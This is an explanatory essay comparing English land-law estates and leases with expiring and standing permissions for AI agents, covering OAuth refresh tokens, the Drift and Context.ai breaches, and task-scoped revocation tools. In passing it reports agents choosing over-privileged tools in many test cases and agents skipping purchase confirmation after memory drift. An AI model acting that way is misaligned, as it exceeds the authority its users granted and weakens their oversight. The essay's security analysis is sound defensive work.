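# Expiring and permanent permissions for AI agents, compared with English land grants

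## Land grants and agent permissions: the terms of the comparison

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by calling software tools and by reading or changing data. One example is the Payables Agent, an invoice assistant in Microsoft's business software Business Central. A scheduled task monitors a company mailbox and forwards vendors' attachments to the agent, which drafts a purchase invoice from them. Whoever sets up the agent assigns it permissions that control which parts of Business Central it can reach. If a company also let an assistant like this send payments, the assistant could read the company's mail and move its money, and the company would need to decide when that access should end.

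The company could reasonably end the assistant's access once the current batch of invoices has gone through, on the last day of the financial year, or when the clerk who asked for the assistant changes jobs. It could also set no end date and leave the access in force until somebody removes it. This takes the least work day to day, which is a large part of its appeal, but it becomes a problem if the company later stops using the assistant and forgets about the access.

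English land law dealt with a similar choice for centuries. A lord could give land with no end date, so that it passed to the holder's heirs, or for a limited time, after which he got it back. In both settings, a grant means that one party gives another the use of land, a tool or data on stated conditions. The comparison bears on whether agents keep less unintended authority when their permissions lapse unless renewed, and whether such permissions set a better precedent than permanent ones.

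### How long a landholder held, and who took next

After the Norman Conquest, the king was the only outright owner of land in England. Everyone else who had land held it "of" somebody and owed rent or service in return. A knight might hold land of a baron, who held it of the king. A landholder had an estate, meaning a right to the land for some length of time.

The fee simple had no end date. When the holder died, it passed to his heir, then to the heir's heir, and it went back to the lord only if the heirs ran out or a holder forfeited it. A narrower version, the fee tail, could pass only to the holder's own descendants. According to the old textbook chapter *Ownership Of Land*, a younger brother could inherit a fee simple but not a fee tail.

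A life estate lasted for one person's life, usually the holder's, and nobody inherited it. When that person died, the land returned to the grantor, unless the grantor had named someone else at the outset to take it next. The grantor's right to have the land back when a lesser grant ended was called the reversion.

The lease, or term of years, ran for a fixed period, even if the tenant died, and the land then returned to the grantor. Lawyers in the first half of the thirteenth century were already treating a lease as something close to a movable possession, so a tenant could leave the remaining years by will, which the holder of a fee simple could not do with his land. Pollock and Maitland, in *Ownership and Possession*, a chapter of their history of English law, explain that many early leases were investments bought with a lump sum, and that a tenant who had invested this way wanted to choose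 who would benefit after him. Pollock and Maitland also cite a lease from 1270 with a term of a hundred years.

Freehold included the life estate, although nobody could inherit it, as well as inheritable estates. *Britton*, a medieval law treatise, defines a freeholder in its second book, *Of Disseisins and Their Remedies*, as a free man who holds to himself and his heirs, "or at the least for term of life". An estate that would end could be freehold only if nobody could date its end in advance. This had little to do with how good a bargain the holder had. Pollock and Maitland observe that a tenant for life on a punishing rent was a freeholder, while a tenant with a very long lease at a trivial rent was not.

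This distinction is also useful for agent permissions. A permission that lasts "until the migration project closes" ends with an event, like a life estate, while one that lasts until 31 March ends on a set date, like a lease. Both are limited, but the first requires a person or system to detect that the project has closed, whereas the second requires only a clock.

"Unfree" tenure describes the holding of a villein, a peasant whose customary rights the king's courts ignored. In the courts' eyes, he merely occupied the land in his lord's name. When Richard de Turville transferred land to the Abbot of Missenden, his steward assembled the villeins and handed them over together with their holdings, and each paid the abbot a penny for leave to stay. Pollock and Maitland call the leaseholder's tenement, by contrast, "in no sense unfree", and even an abbot could hold a lease. According to a story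 current at St Albans, the abbot there leased the manor of Aldenham to the Abbot of Westminster for twenty years, in the Conqueror's reign, at a rent of a hundred shillings. Unfree tenure was not necessarily short, since by custom a villein family might stay on the same plot for generations.

Under section 1 of the *Law of Property Act 1925*, only two estates can now exist at law in England and Wales: the fee simple absolute in possession, which has no end date, and the term of years absolute, which has a fixed one. A life interest can still exist, but only in equity, typically under a trust.

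Relief was the payment that each heir owed the lord before taking up inherited land. The amount varied a good deal over time. No relief was owed on a life estate, because it had no heir.

### How an agent gets access

A permission is a recorded rule that lets an agent perform a kind of action on a resource, such as reading messages in the invoices mailbox. Its authority comes from somebody who already has it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a grant to an agent as delegating part of the user's authority, under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. For example, the person who activates the invoice assistant needs "Read and manage" access to the mailbox, according to Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent (preview)*. Medieval lawyers had much the same rule for land. According to *Britton*, nobody can effectively give land he has no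 right to, and a buyer who takes a larger estate than the seller could convey risks ejection by the person with the better right.

AI agents usually get permissions through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to an account without handing over the password. OAuth is the primary method for authorizing agents in the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to outside tools and data, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

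For the invoice assistant, an administrator would first approve the access. A program called the authorization server would then register the approval and issue a token, a digital credential that the agent presents to prove that it holds a permission. The token has a lifetime and a scope, which sets out what the agent can use it for (reading mail, perhaps, but not deleting it). When the agent needs the day's messages, it sends the token to the mail service, which checks the token and returns the messages if it is valid. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2020), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes this general sequence, in which an access token is a string that represents "specific scopes and durations of access".

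The service at the end of the chain makes the actual decision. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) explains that a scope limits what a program may do on a user's behalf, but the service that holds the resource still has to determine what the user may do. The payments system is a separate service with its own check, so a right to read an invoice does not include a right to pay it. Zhou and Zhang make the more general point that a valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next.

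Limits on an agent are more secure when the service enforces them than when they are only in the agent's instructions. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) considers an agent that books flights. Its user could give it a credit card number and tell it to stay within budget, but then the budget holds only if the agent is reliable and resists attack. The paper proposes that the booking service store the card and enforce a spending limit. The same applies to time limits, because telling an agent to stop using a mailbox in April does not end its permission to use it.

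### What expires, and what does not

Expiry ends a permission at a set time without anyone acting. Revocation is a decision to end a permission before its term is up. Both words also apply to tokens, which causes much confusion because a token can expire while the permission behind it continues.

*Grant Management for OAuth 2.0* (Lodderstedt, Low and Postnikov, 2023), a draft extension of the standard, uses the phrase "underlying grant" for the permissions behind a program's tokens. It notes that OAuth has no explicit representation of these permissions. A program cannot check with the authorization server whether its permissions still stand, and can find out only by making a request that succeeds or fails. In the draft's sample exchange, the access token lasts 3,600 seconds (one hour). The same reply contains a refresh token, which the program can exchange for a new access token when the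 old one expires, usually without anyone's approval. An invoice assistant that ran this way around the clock for a year would use 8,760 access tokens, each expiring after an hour, under a single permission that never ended.

The draft also distinguishes between revoking a token and revoking the permissions behind it. Cancelling a token need not cancel the permissions, and the authorization server may keep them so that the program can reconnect later. If the permissions are cancelled, the server must also cancel the refresh tokens. It only "should" cancel access tokens, so one the agent already has could keep working until its one-hour lifetime ends. The draft includes an optional field for an expiry date on the permissions themselves.

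The identity software company Ping Identity distinguishes persistent grants, which typically last longer than their access tokens, from transient grants, which are valid only as long as the token is. It counts a grant as transient when a program logs in with its own credentials instead of a user's. But such a program can normally request another token a minute later, under a policy that an administrator configured in advance and that may have no end date. So a company that reports that its agents' access expires every hour may mean only that their tokens do.

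Short-lived tokens are still useful because a thief who copies one can use it for an hour rather than a year. But a token expires at a set age, which has no fixed relation to how long the work takes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how a token may remain valid after the task is complete, or may expire partway through and force a new authorization without anyone reconstructing what the access was for.

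### The counterparts

The comparison therefore has to be between land grants and permissions, not tokens. A token is more like a gate pass that a tenant collects each morning, and losing it does not end the lease.

| Part | English land law | Agent permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Grantor | Lord or landlord | User or company that controls the resource |
| Holder | Tenant | Agent, acting for its user |
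| Term | No end date, a lifetime, or a number of years | No end date, until some event, or until a set date |
| Reversion | Grantor's right to have the land back | Grantor's sole control of the resource once the permission ends |
| Heir | Person who inherits the fee simple | Successor: a new version, copy or replacement of the agent |
| Relief | Payment before the heir takes up the land | Any check or approval before the successor takes over the permissions |

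Grantor and term each have a close counterpart, and most of the argument about expiry depends on the term row. Heir and successor match only loosely. An heir took over because somebody had died, but a company can run the old version of an agent beside the new one, or start many copies at once. Relief has the weakest counterpart, since a lord took relief largely for the revenue, while a company checks a successor agent to get information.

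The table has no row for the sponsor, the person who is answerable for an agent and either asks for its permissions to be renewed or lets them lapse. This is because a tenant who wanted another seven years asked for them himself.

### Where the match fails

Tenants held land for their own benefit. They took the crops, and many had paid for them in advance. In 1181, one tenant paid a lump sum for twenty-nine years and owed no further rent. An AI agent with access to a mailbox doesn't benefit from it in this way. In South and colleagues' scheme, the agent acts for a specific human user, and a service should be able to verify who that user is.

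The medieval figure who most resembles an agent is probably the bailiff, who looked after property for somebody else, or the villein, whom the king's courts saw as occupying land in another's name. Neither held a lease, but *Ownership Of Land* repeats an older view that the law regarded a tenant for a fixed number of years as a sort of bailiff whom the lord had put on the land. That would make leaseholders more like agents. Pollock and Maitland reject this view on strong evidence, since the early leaseholders they can trace include several abbots who had paid large sums for their terms and were not servants. Pollock and Maitland instead blame the leaseholder's lower legal standing on judges who had borrowed a Roman theory of possession, which they call a "youthful flirtation with Romanism".

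Tenants could also enforce their rights in court, though freeholders gained this protection before leaseholders. The king's courts gave a quick remedy for disseisin, or wrongful ejection, but the rule in *Britton* is that "there can be no disseisin except of a freehold." Around 1200 a leaseholder could sue his landlord on their agreement, but he could not sue to recover the land from a stranger who threw him out, and anyone who bought the land from the landlord could evict him. A new action of about 1239 let him recover the land, though in practice only from such a buyer. A statute of 1278 let him intervene in some lawsuits that would otherwise have ended his lease without his taking part. As the law of trespass developed, he could get damages from other intruders, but the courts did not decide that he could use it to recover the land itself until the end of the Middle Ages.

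A twenty-year lease returned the land to the landlord at the end of the twentieth year and, once the courts had finished developing the law, also kept him out until then. An expiry date on an agent's permission only ends the access. No court protects the agent's term, so a company that grants a ninety-day permission can revoke it on the second day, and the agent has no ground for complaint. If anybody suffers when access ends too early, it is a person who relied on the agent, such as a supplier whose invoice goes unpaid because the assistant lost access halfway through a batch. Most of land law's lessons about fairness to the holder therefore fall outside the comparison, which instead concerns what grantors meant to give, for how long, and whether they noticed when the time was up.

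Grantors of land also had an easier time knowing what they had granted, since a lord who leased out a field knew which one it was. A user gives an agent a goal, and the agent chooses how to pursue it, which may involve different files and services from one day to the next. Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to limit an agent to the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment. One natural response is to grant broad permissions, but a broad permission does more damage than a narrow one if it outlasts its purpose.

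A lord who leased out a manor could not farm it until the lease ended, so he had good reason to remember the end date. A company that gives an agent access to a mailbox can usually keep reading the mail. The Payables Agent is a partial exception, since Microsoft advises giving it "full ownership" of its mailbox so that employees do not read or remove messages by accident. But grantors can still use most of the data they share, so they have no daily reminder that the permission exists. Software does not currently make up for this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep memory and other state between tasks, found that only 72 dealt with authority. Those works describe many ways to grant and check permissions, but almost none to withdraw them as circumstances change or let them lapse over time.

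## How agents come to hold permissions nobody meant them to keep

Suppose the invoice assistant starts in January with permission to read one mailbox. In March an auditor needs some old contracts, so somebody lets the assistant search the contracts folder. In June the finance team lets it send payments for a two-week trial, then decides not to use it for that. By September the assistant needs only the mailbox, but it can still search the contracts and send money because nobody removed those permissions.

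A standing permission stays in force between tasks until somebody removes it. It becomes an unneeded permission when the reason for granting it has gone, as the contracts folder permission did when the audit finished. An agent's accumulated unintended authority is the set of unneeded permissions it can still use. In September, the assistant had two. If the company then deleted the contracts folder, the assistant would have one, even if the old permission stayed on record.

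This definition leaves out permissions that were too broad from the start, such as access to a whole mailbox for an agent that needs one folder. These are also a problem, but an end date does less to fix them, because whoever renews one gives the agent the same excess access for another term. Land grants were less likely to become unneeded, because a tenant could keep harvesting a field for as long as he held it.

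### How the permissions pile up

When a coding agent wants to run a command, the program around it often stops and asks the user, who can approve the command once or choose to always allow it. Choosing "always allow" typically adds a line to a settings file, and the program no longer asks about that command. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) includes a settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that lets the agent run almost any shell command and edit files without approval, but blocks access to the web and to the user's private keys. These rules were reasonable where they were first used, because the researchers wrote them for a particular project and turned on a sandbox, which walls the agent off from the rest of the computer. But none of the rules has an end date, so they would still apply if somebody reused the folder for other work a year later.

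Saved approvals add up faster when each one covers more. A rule for one exact command applies only when the agent repeats that command, whereas a rule for a whole tool applies to everything the agent later does with it. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that after 64 ordinary tasks, about 11% to 100% of the actions that had once needed approval ran without it, depending on the agent's rules.

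Trials of AI agents tend to leave working API keys behind. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to a service, and anybody who has the string can use the service. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US standards institute, describes long-lived keys and tokens as often the fastest way to get a trial running. The key still works after the trial ends, possibly for years, until somebody cancels it. It usually gives access to everything the service offers, and people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST also points out that companies commonly run short-lived agents without realising that the credentials should be short-lived too.

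Failed pilots are probably more likely than successful ones to leave agents with permissions nobody meant them to keep, because people stop thinking about a pilot once it fails. If a pilot succeeds, the company turns it into a regular service, and somebody is likely to look at its access along the way.

Some agents have excess permissions from their first day because they run under a person's existing account. Suppose a clerk moved from payroll to purchasing four years ago and nobody removed her access to the payroll files. If she starts an agent on her computer under her account, the agent can open those files too. NIST describes this kind of local deployment as common and convenient, but warns that it lets the agent impersonate the user and use everything the user can access. The agent may also find credentials left behind by other people or programs. Putting an expiry date on the agent's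 own permissions would not end its access to the payroll files, because the agent is using the clerk's permissions.

A permission can also become excessive without anyone at the company doing anything. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026), a study of cloud software, notes that this happens when cloud providers divide their permissions more finely. Suppose a provider at first offered only a single permission for both reading and deleting files, so a company that only needed to read files had to take both. Once the provider offers reading separately, the company's old permission is broader than necessary, although it was the narrowest available when the company chose it.

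*Always-On Agents* describes work by Xu and colleagues on how routine interactions can gradually make an agent with a long memory less likely to stop and ask for confirmation. If a user says in many conversations that they like fast checkout, the agent can come to treat that preference as permission to skip confirmation on a purchase. This falls outside the definition above because nobody has recorded a new permission, but the agent still ends up doing more on its own than the user agreed to.

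### Why nobody removes them

Nobody can safely remove a permission without finding out whether the agent still needs it, and the records rarely include the reason for granting it. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a tool that tests this for coding agents, whose users often keep a file of standing rules in the code repository. The tool runs a coding task in a sandbox with all the permissions a rule specifies, then runs it again without one of them. If the agent still completes the task, the tool reports that permission as suspicious.

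This is a sensible test, but it takes extra runs for each permission and covers only the task somebody thought to try. The invoice assistant might use one permission only when it closes the books at the end of the financial year, so a test in July would suggest that it doesn't need it.

Administrators also have an incentive to leave permissions in place. An administrator who removes a permission the agent still needs will be blamed when, for example, a supplier goes unpaid. Leaving an unneeded permission in place usually causes no trouble, and she would get no credit for preventing a break-in by removing it. The sponsor, who is supposed to answer for the agent, may know what the permission was for but has little reason to raise the subject while the agent is working. If the sponsor has left the company, there may be nobody who knows.

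Companies followed this pattern long before they had AI agents. Security researchers have argued since the 1970s that a person or program should have only the access that the current task requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that companies gave employees permissions by role instead, because nobody could reset each person's access for every task. An accounts clerk got all the access that accounts clerks might need and kept it until she changed jobs, or longer.

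The paper argues that this excuse doesn't apply to agents. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and work out the permissions before the agent starts. This would make narrow permissions less work to grant, but the software has to read the task correctly. It also wouldn't change the permissions agents already have.

Leaving people with more access than they need has been less dangerous than it sounds. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) says that excess authority persists because its holders never use most of it. A clerk who can still open the payroll files probably has no interest in doing so, and may not know that she can.

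Agents are less predictable about this. The same paper cites an experiment with 544 scenarios that tested whether agents would pick a tool with more privileges when a more limited one would have worked. Six of the 11 agents did this in more than 30% of cases. The rate in ordinary use could well be different, but a company that leaves an agent with a spare permission should not count on the agent to ignore it.

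### What the field data show

The largest counts of excess permissions come from ordinary software and cloud accounts rather than AI agents, but they are relevant because agents generally reach data through the same access controls. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a count of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site where programmers store and build code. Of those workflows, 99.8% had more access than they needed.

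*Permissions on the Loose* explains most clearly how it arrived at its figures. It studied serverless applications, which a cloud provider runs on demand so that the customer doesn't have to manage a server. The researchers built a tool that identifies which cloud services an application uses, works out the permissions this requires and compares them with the permissions the developers granted. On average, the applications had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55.

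Much of the excess came from developers saving themselves work. Some wrote a wildcard, which grants every permission that matches a pattern. The researchers calculated that applications with wildcards could lose 99% of their permissions and still run. Other developers wrote a single policy for a whole application instead of one for each function in it. The single policies granted about 96 times what the application needed, compared with 3.6 times for the separate ones. In 18.8% of the applications, an intruder could use unnecessary permissions to gain still more access.

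These figures compare what a program is allowed to do with what it does or needs to do, so they don't show how many of the excess permissions were once useful and how many never were. In the serverless study, the wildcards and single policies suggest that a large share of the permissions was excessive from the beginning. Expiry would help if the owner had stopped using the application, but an owner who still used it every day would probably renew the whole policy, including the permissions the application didn't need.

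There is less data on agents themselves. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) searched 10,008 code repositories for files that configure coding agents. Only 31 of the 6,145 files found (0.5%) explicitly stated what the agent was permitted to do, compared with 33% of the GitHub workflow files in the same repositories. The researchers identified the statements in the agent files by searching for text patterns and discarded 6 of the 37 apparent matches, so the 0.5% figure is rough, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

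If a file doesn't mention permissions, a reviewer can't tell from it what the agent is allowed to do. The agent doesn't necessarily have wide access, since somebody may have set limits elsewhere.

The same study measured how often people revised these files. Of the 443 files of rules for Cursor, an AI code editor, 63% had exactly one commit, meaning that nobody saved a change after the file was first saved. The figure for workflow files was 14%. Some of the Cursor files may have been new, but the pattern fits the idea that people set up an agent, find that it works and don't return to the settings.

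Agents can also gain excess access through skills, which are packages of instructions, and sometimes code, that people publish for others to add to their agents. *SkillScope* (2026) checked published skills for actions that went beyond what the skill needed and found that such actions were widespread. General tools were the largest category, with 2,211 skills, or about a third of those it identified. Most of the excess came from the written instructions rather than the code, so a check designed for ordinary software might miss it.

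*Always-On Agents* tracked six properties of retained information across 435 works and found the fewest works, 72, on authority. It also found that 269 works covered retrieving stored information, while 66 covered forgetting it. Most of the survey's searches targeted work on control and removal, so the imbalance is unlikely to come from searching only in the wrong places, although the survey describes its counts as estimates, not a census.

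Little research has been done on letting authority lapse. One exception is a protocol by Deochake and colleagues, under which an agent's delegated authority expires automatically soon after the parent agent that started it stops running. Some companies may already put end dates on permissions, but a company that wanted to do so for its agents would find little published advice.

### The Drift break-in

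Drift powers an AI chatbot that many companies have on their websites (Krebs on Security, 2025). Companies could connect it to Salesforce, the service where they keep their customer records, and Drift then stored an OAuth token for the connection. Salesloft, a sales software company, bought Drift in 2024.

By Salesloft's own account, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, intruders had access to its GitHub account at some point between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruders used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. They searched the data for passwords and keys that might let them into other systems. On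 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token.

One victim was SpyCloud, which sells protection against stolen identity data. According to SpyCloud's *Salesloft Drift Incident*, the company was a former customer of Salesloft and Drift, but its Salesforce account still had a live Drift token. The intruders probably reached ordinary customer-relationship records, and SpyCloud had to tell its customers that the intruders had exposed data about their dealings with the company. SpyCloud cut off the token as soon as it heard about the break-in. The chatbot had no reason to read those records after SpyCloud stopped being a customer, so the harm came from a permission that was unneeded in the strict sense.

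An expiring permission would have prevented the theft if it had ended with the contract, since SpyCloud had already left. If it had run for a fixed term, the outcome would have depended on when somebody last granted or renewed it, and SpyCloud doesn't say when it stopped being a customer. A 90-day permission would have lapsed before the thefts began on 8 August 2025 if it was last granted or renewed before 10 May 2025, and a one-year permission if it was last granted or renewed before 8 August 2024.

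The permission itself would have had to expire, not just the access tokens, because Drift's connections also had refresh tokens, which Larsen and colleagues list among the tokens revoked on 20 August.

For companies that were still using Drift, expiry would have made much less difference. They wanted the chatbot to read their records, so they would presumably have renewed the permission, and the intruders would still have stolen a valid token. SpyCloud believes the break-in affected hundreds of other Salesloft customers. None of these accounts gives the number of customers that had already left, so we can't tell how much of the total harm expiry would have prevented. My guess is a small part, but for a former customer like SpyCloud it could have been all of it.

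A later break-in is harder to judge. In June 2025 Context.ai released office tools that let AI agents act in a user's other applications. At least one employee of Vercel, a web hosting company, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Intruders later stole tokens from Context.ai, and Trend Micro dates their use of the employee's token to March 2026. Vercel (2026) says the intruders took over the employee's Google account, moved from there into Vercel's systems and read customers' stored settings, which can include passwords and keys.

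The permission was about nine months old at most, so a one-year term would not have ended it in time. A 90-day term would have, if the employee granted the permission before December 2025 and didn't renew it. But Vercel describes Context.ai as a tool the employee used, and someone who still wanted it might well have clicked "Allow All" again. A permission limited to the few files the agents needed would have given the intruders less access, however old it was.

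## How a fixed term ends a grant

A company that gives an agent a 90-day permission knows at the start when the permission will end. English judges have long required the same of a lease. When the lease begins, the landlord and tenant must be able to tell the latest date it could end. They can agree that some event will end it sooner, but a lease without a latest date is not a valid term of years.

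### Leases with no end date

People have often wanted to let land until some event happened. In *Lace v Chantler* (1944), the rent book for a house included the words "furnished for duration", meaning the duration of the Second World War. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a valid lease, because nobody could tell at the start how long the war would last. One of the lawyers argued that the end date would eventually become certain, but Lord Greene replied that it had to be certain when the lease took effect. Parliament passed an Act that year turning such leases into ten-year terms, which either side could end with a month's notice once the war was over.

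Sometimes the event that would end a grant never happens. In 1930 the London County Council let a strip of land beside Walworth Road, in south London, to a man named Nathan for £30 a year, until the council needed it to widen the road. The agreement came before the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, in *Prudential Assurance Company Ltd v London Residuary Body* (1992). After more than sixty years nobody had widened the road, and the strip's new owners had no power to do so. A commercial rent would have been over £10,000 a year. If the 1930 agreement was a valid lease, the tenant could keep the strip for ever for £30 a year.

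The judges held that it was not. Nathan had moved in and paid a yearly rent, so he had become a tenant from year to year, and the landlord could end the tenancy with six months' notice. Lord Templeman pointed out that the council could have avoided the problem by granting a lease of five or ten years that it could end early if it needed the land.

The rule came up again in the UK Supreme Court's *Berrisford (FC) v Mexfield Housing Co-operative Limited* (2011). Ruza Berrisford had sold her house in Barnet to a housing co-operative in 1993, under a scheme for people struggling with their mortgages, and rented it back from month to month. The co-operative could end the tenancy only in specified circumstances, such as unpaid rent. In 2008 it gave her notice without relying on any of them. It argued that the agreement had no certain end and so could not be a lease on its own terms, and that she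 therefore had only an ordinary weekly or monthly tenancy.

The court agreed that the term was uncertain, but Berrisford kept her home. Before 1926, judges treated a lease of uncertain length as lasting for the tenant's life, unless the agreed event came first. The Law of Property Act 1925 turned leases for life at a rent into 90-year terms, which the landlord can end by notice after the tenant's death. Berrisford therefore had a 90-year lease. This argument would not have helped the company that held the Walworth Road strip in 1992, because a company cannot have a lease for its own life.

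The judges in Berrisford's case disliked the rule. Lord Neuberger saw "no apparent practical justification" for it, and Lady Hale compared it to *Alice in Wonderland*. They kept it partly because it was centuries old and a change might upset existing titles to land. But the Walworth Road case suggests that the rule has some practical value, at least for the grantor. Both sides had expected a short arrangement, and the rule let the owners get out of it when the event that was meant to end it never happened.

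### What happens when the lease runs out

A tenant's right ends when the term of the lease runs out, and the land returns to the landlord by reversion. The landlord doesn't have to decide anything for this to happen. If the landlord wants the tenant to stay, they need a new agreement.

A periodic tenancy, by contrast, continues by default, running from week to week, month to month or year to year until the landlord or tenant gives notice. In Berrisford's case, Lady Hale explained how judges reconcile this with the rule that a term must be certain. Each period has a definite end, and the law assumes a new letting at that point unless somebody has given notice. The term is therefore certain in theory, even though nobody knows how long the tenancy will actually last.

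The end of a lease also doesn't remove the tenant from the house. Under the Protection from Eviction Act 1977, the owner needs a court order to evict a tenant whose lease has ended. If the tenant stays and the landlord keeps accepting rent, a court may infer that they have agreed to a new periodic tenancy. Nathan became a yearly tenant by similar reasoning, although his original lease had been invalid from the start.

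Scottish law makes it even easier for the tenant to stay. In the UK Supreme Court judgment, Lord Hope compared the law in Scotland, where a tenant who stays without a new agreement normally continues on the old terms from year to year until one side gives notice. In either country, a landlord who forgets the end date and keeps accepting rent may have a tenant again.

### Ending a permission by the clock

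It is harder for an agent to stay on past its term by accident. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specification, a service must reject any request with an expired token, so nobody has to remember the date or go to court. The Model Context Protocol (2026) also advises authorization servers to issue short-lived access tokens. The software company Arcade, whose staff includes someone who worked on the protocol's guidance, gives 15 minutes as an example of a token's lifetime.

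Many agent tasks take longer than that. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the protocol, says that OAuth systems were often designed for short interactions between a user and a program, whereas an agent may work for a long time across several systems. The July 2026 version of the protocol therefore specifies how the program running an agent can request a refresh token.

Suppose a user approves the invoice assistant's access to a mailbox at 9:00 on Monday:

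1. The authorization server issues an access token that expires at 10:00, along with a refresh token.
2. At 9:55 the program sends the refresh token to the authorization server, which returns a second access token that expires at 10:55. It may also return a new refresh token to replace the old one.
3. At 10:50 the program does the same again and gets a third access token.

An agent's access can continue for years without another approval, as long as the authorization server keeps accepting the refresh tokens. This is much closer to a periodic tenancy than to a fixed-term lease. The tokens are like the weeks of a weekly tenancy, and the access continues until somebody gives notice.

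The refresh token could have its own end date, but the standards do not require one. The Model Context Protocol lets the authorization server decide whether to issue refresh tokens, and its section on them sets no maximum lifetime. A program can request a refresh token through a scope named "offline_access", which the protocol describes as the program's request for long-lived access, not a requirement of the mailbox or other resource. OAuth 2.0, the older standard it builds on, describes refresh tokens only as "typically long-lasting".

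*OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026), a draft extension to the standard by an engineer at Google, would let an authorization server tell a program about two separate time limits. The first is how long the user's permission has left. The second is how long the program can hold a refresh token without exchanging it. In Watson's example, the user has granted ten days of access and the server requires an exchange at least every seven days.

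| Day of exchange | Unused refresh token expires after | User's authorization ends after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 days | 10 days |
| 2 | 7 days | 8 days |
| 7 | 3 days | 3 days |

On day 7 the refresh token gets only three days, because no token may outlast the user's authorization. If the program had waited until day 8 to make its first exchange, the server would have refused it, even though the authorization had two days left.

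In general, if a program receives a refresh token at time *t*, the token lasts until *t* + *u* or *E*, whichever is earlier, where *u* is the limit on unused tokens and *E* is the end of the user's authorization. Each exchange moves *t* forward, but *E* stays where it is. If the server sets no *E*, an agent that runs every morning can satisfy a seven-day limit for ever. So *E* is the counterpart of the last day of a lease, and Watson's draft leaves it optional. A server can leave it out, or set it to something like ten years, which for most agents comes to the same thing. (The draft itself had a firmer limit: like all IETF drafts it was valid for no more than six months, and it was due to expire on 9 November 2026.)

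Watson attaches the end date to scopes, so one agent can have permissions of different lengths. The company in the earlier example could have let its assistant read the mailbox for a year but send payments only for the two weeks of the trial. Watson recommends that the server report the shorter time when one refresh token covers both permissions. A program might then ask the user to approve mailbox access again sooner than necessary, which is annoying but fairly harmless.

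Separate dates would also help when an agent asks for more access. The Model Context Protocol advises the program to request the new scopes together with those it has requested before. Otherwise, an assistant that asked for the contracts folder might lose access to the mailbox. But this also carries old scopes into each new token, whether or not the agent still needs them, so the assistant's request for the contracts folder could also include the payments permission.

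### Ending a permission through disuse

A permission can also end because nobody has used it for a while. Since Android 11, released in 2020, Google's phone operating system has withdrawn sensitive permissions, such as access to the camera or location, from apps that people have not used for a few months. An app that loses a permission has to ask for it again. Watson's limit on unused refresh tokens applies the same idea to online accounts.

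Ending a permission when it goes unused is convenient because nobody has to predict how long the work will take. This rule suits failed trials and abandoned connections. It might have ended the Drift token that SpyCloud left behind, if Drift had stopped exchanging the token once SpyCloud was no longer a customer.

Revoking unused permissions works less well for agents that run on a schedule. A phone app mostly sits idle once its owner loses interest, but an invoice assistant that checks a mailbox every morning will keep checking it after the company has switched to other software and stopped reading the assistant's drafts. The permission is still in use, even though the company no longer needs it.

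The rule can also end a permission that is still needed. A 90-day limit would remove the one the assistant uses only once a year, to close the books. A refresh token also often covers several scopes, so reading the mailbox every day could keep an unused permission for the contracts folder from expiring. Watson notes that a program can hold separate refresh tokens for different kinds of access, but it then has more tokens to manage and the user has more requests to approve.

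Landlords can write something similar into a tenancy. Berrisford had agreed to use the house as her only or main home, and the co-operative could end the tenancy if she broke that promise. Android's process is automatic, but somebody at the co-operative would have had to notice that she had moved out and then act on it.

### Ending a permission when the task is done

Many permissions most naturally end when the work is finished. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools and withdraws temporary access once the reason for it is gone.

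Before the agent starts, somebody writes a task contract. It lists the files and tools the agent starts with, others it may request, and those that are off limits. It also specifies which events end a temporary grant. In the main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout setting to a program. Most of the work is in the file that handles requests from other software, but the agent also has to change the file that converts data into a form the program can send or store.

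1. **Initial access.** The agent can read and edit the first file and its test, and can run the test. It can't open the second file. When it tries to read some packaging notes, PORTICO refuses, because the contract puts them off limits.
2. **Request.** The agent asks for access to the second file.
3. **Grant.** The contract lists that file as available on request, so PORTICO approves. It gives the agent two handles, which are references that the agent must use in later calls. One is for reading the file and the other is for editing it.
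4. **Use.** The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
5. **Closure.** The tests pass. PORTICO ends the grant and removes both handles from the options it shows the agent.
6. **Refusal.** The agent tries an old handle, and PORTICO rejects it before anything happens to the file. The agent may still remember the file's name, but the name alone does not open it.

PORTICO relies on events it can observe or receives from a trusted source, such as a test it has launched or a person's decision. The agent therefore cannot keep a grant open by writing that it needs more time, or close one by announcing that it has finished. Reopening the file takes a new event, such as a human approval or the start of another phase of the work. This is more reliable than asking the agent, but it limits the method to tasks whose completion can be checked. A passing test is often enough to show that a coding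 task is finished, but there is no equally simple test for whether an assistant has finished helping with an audit.

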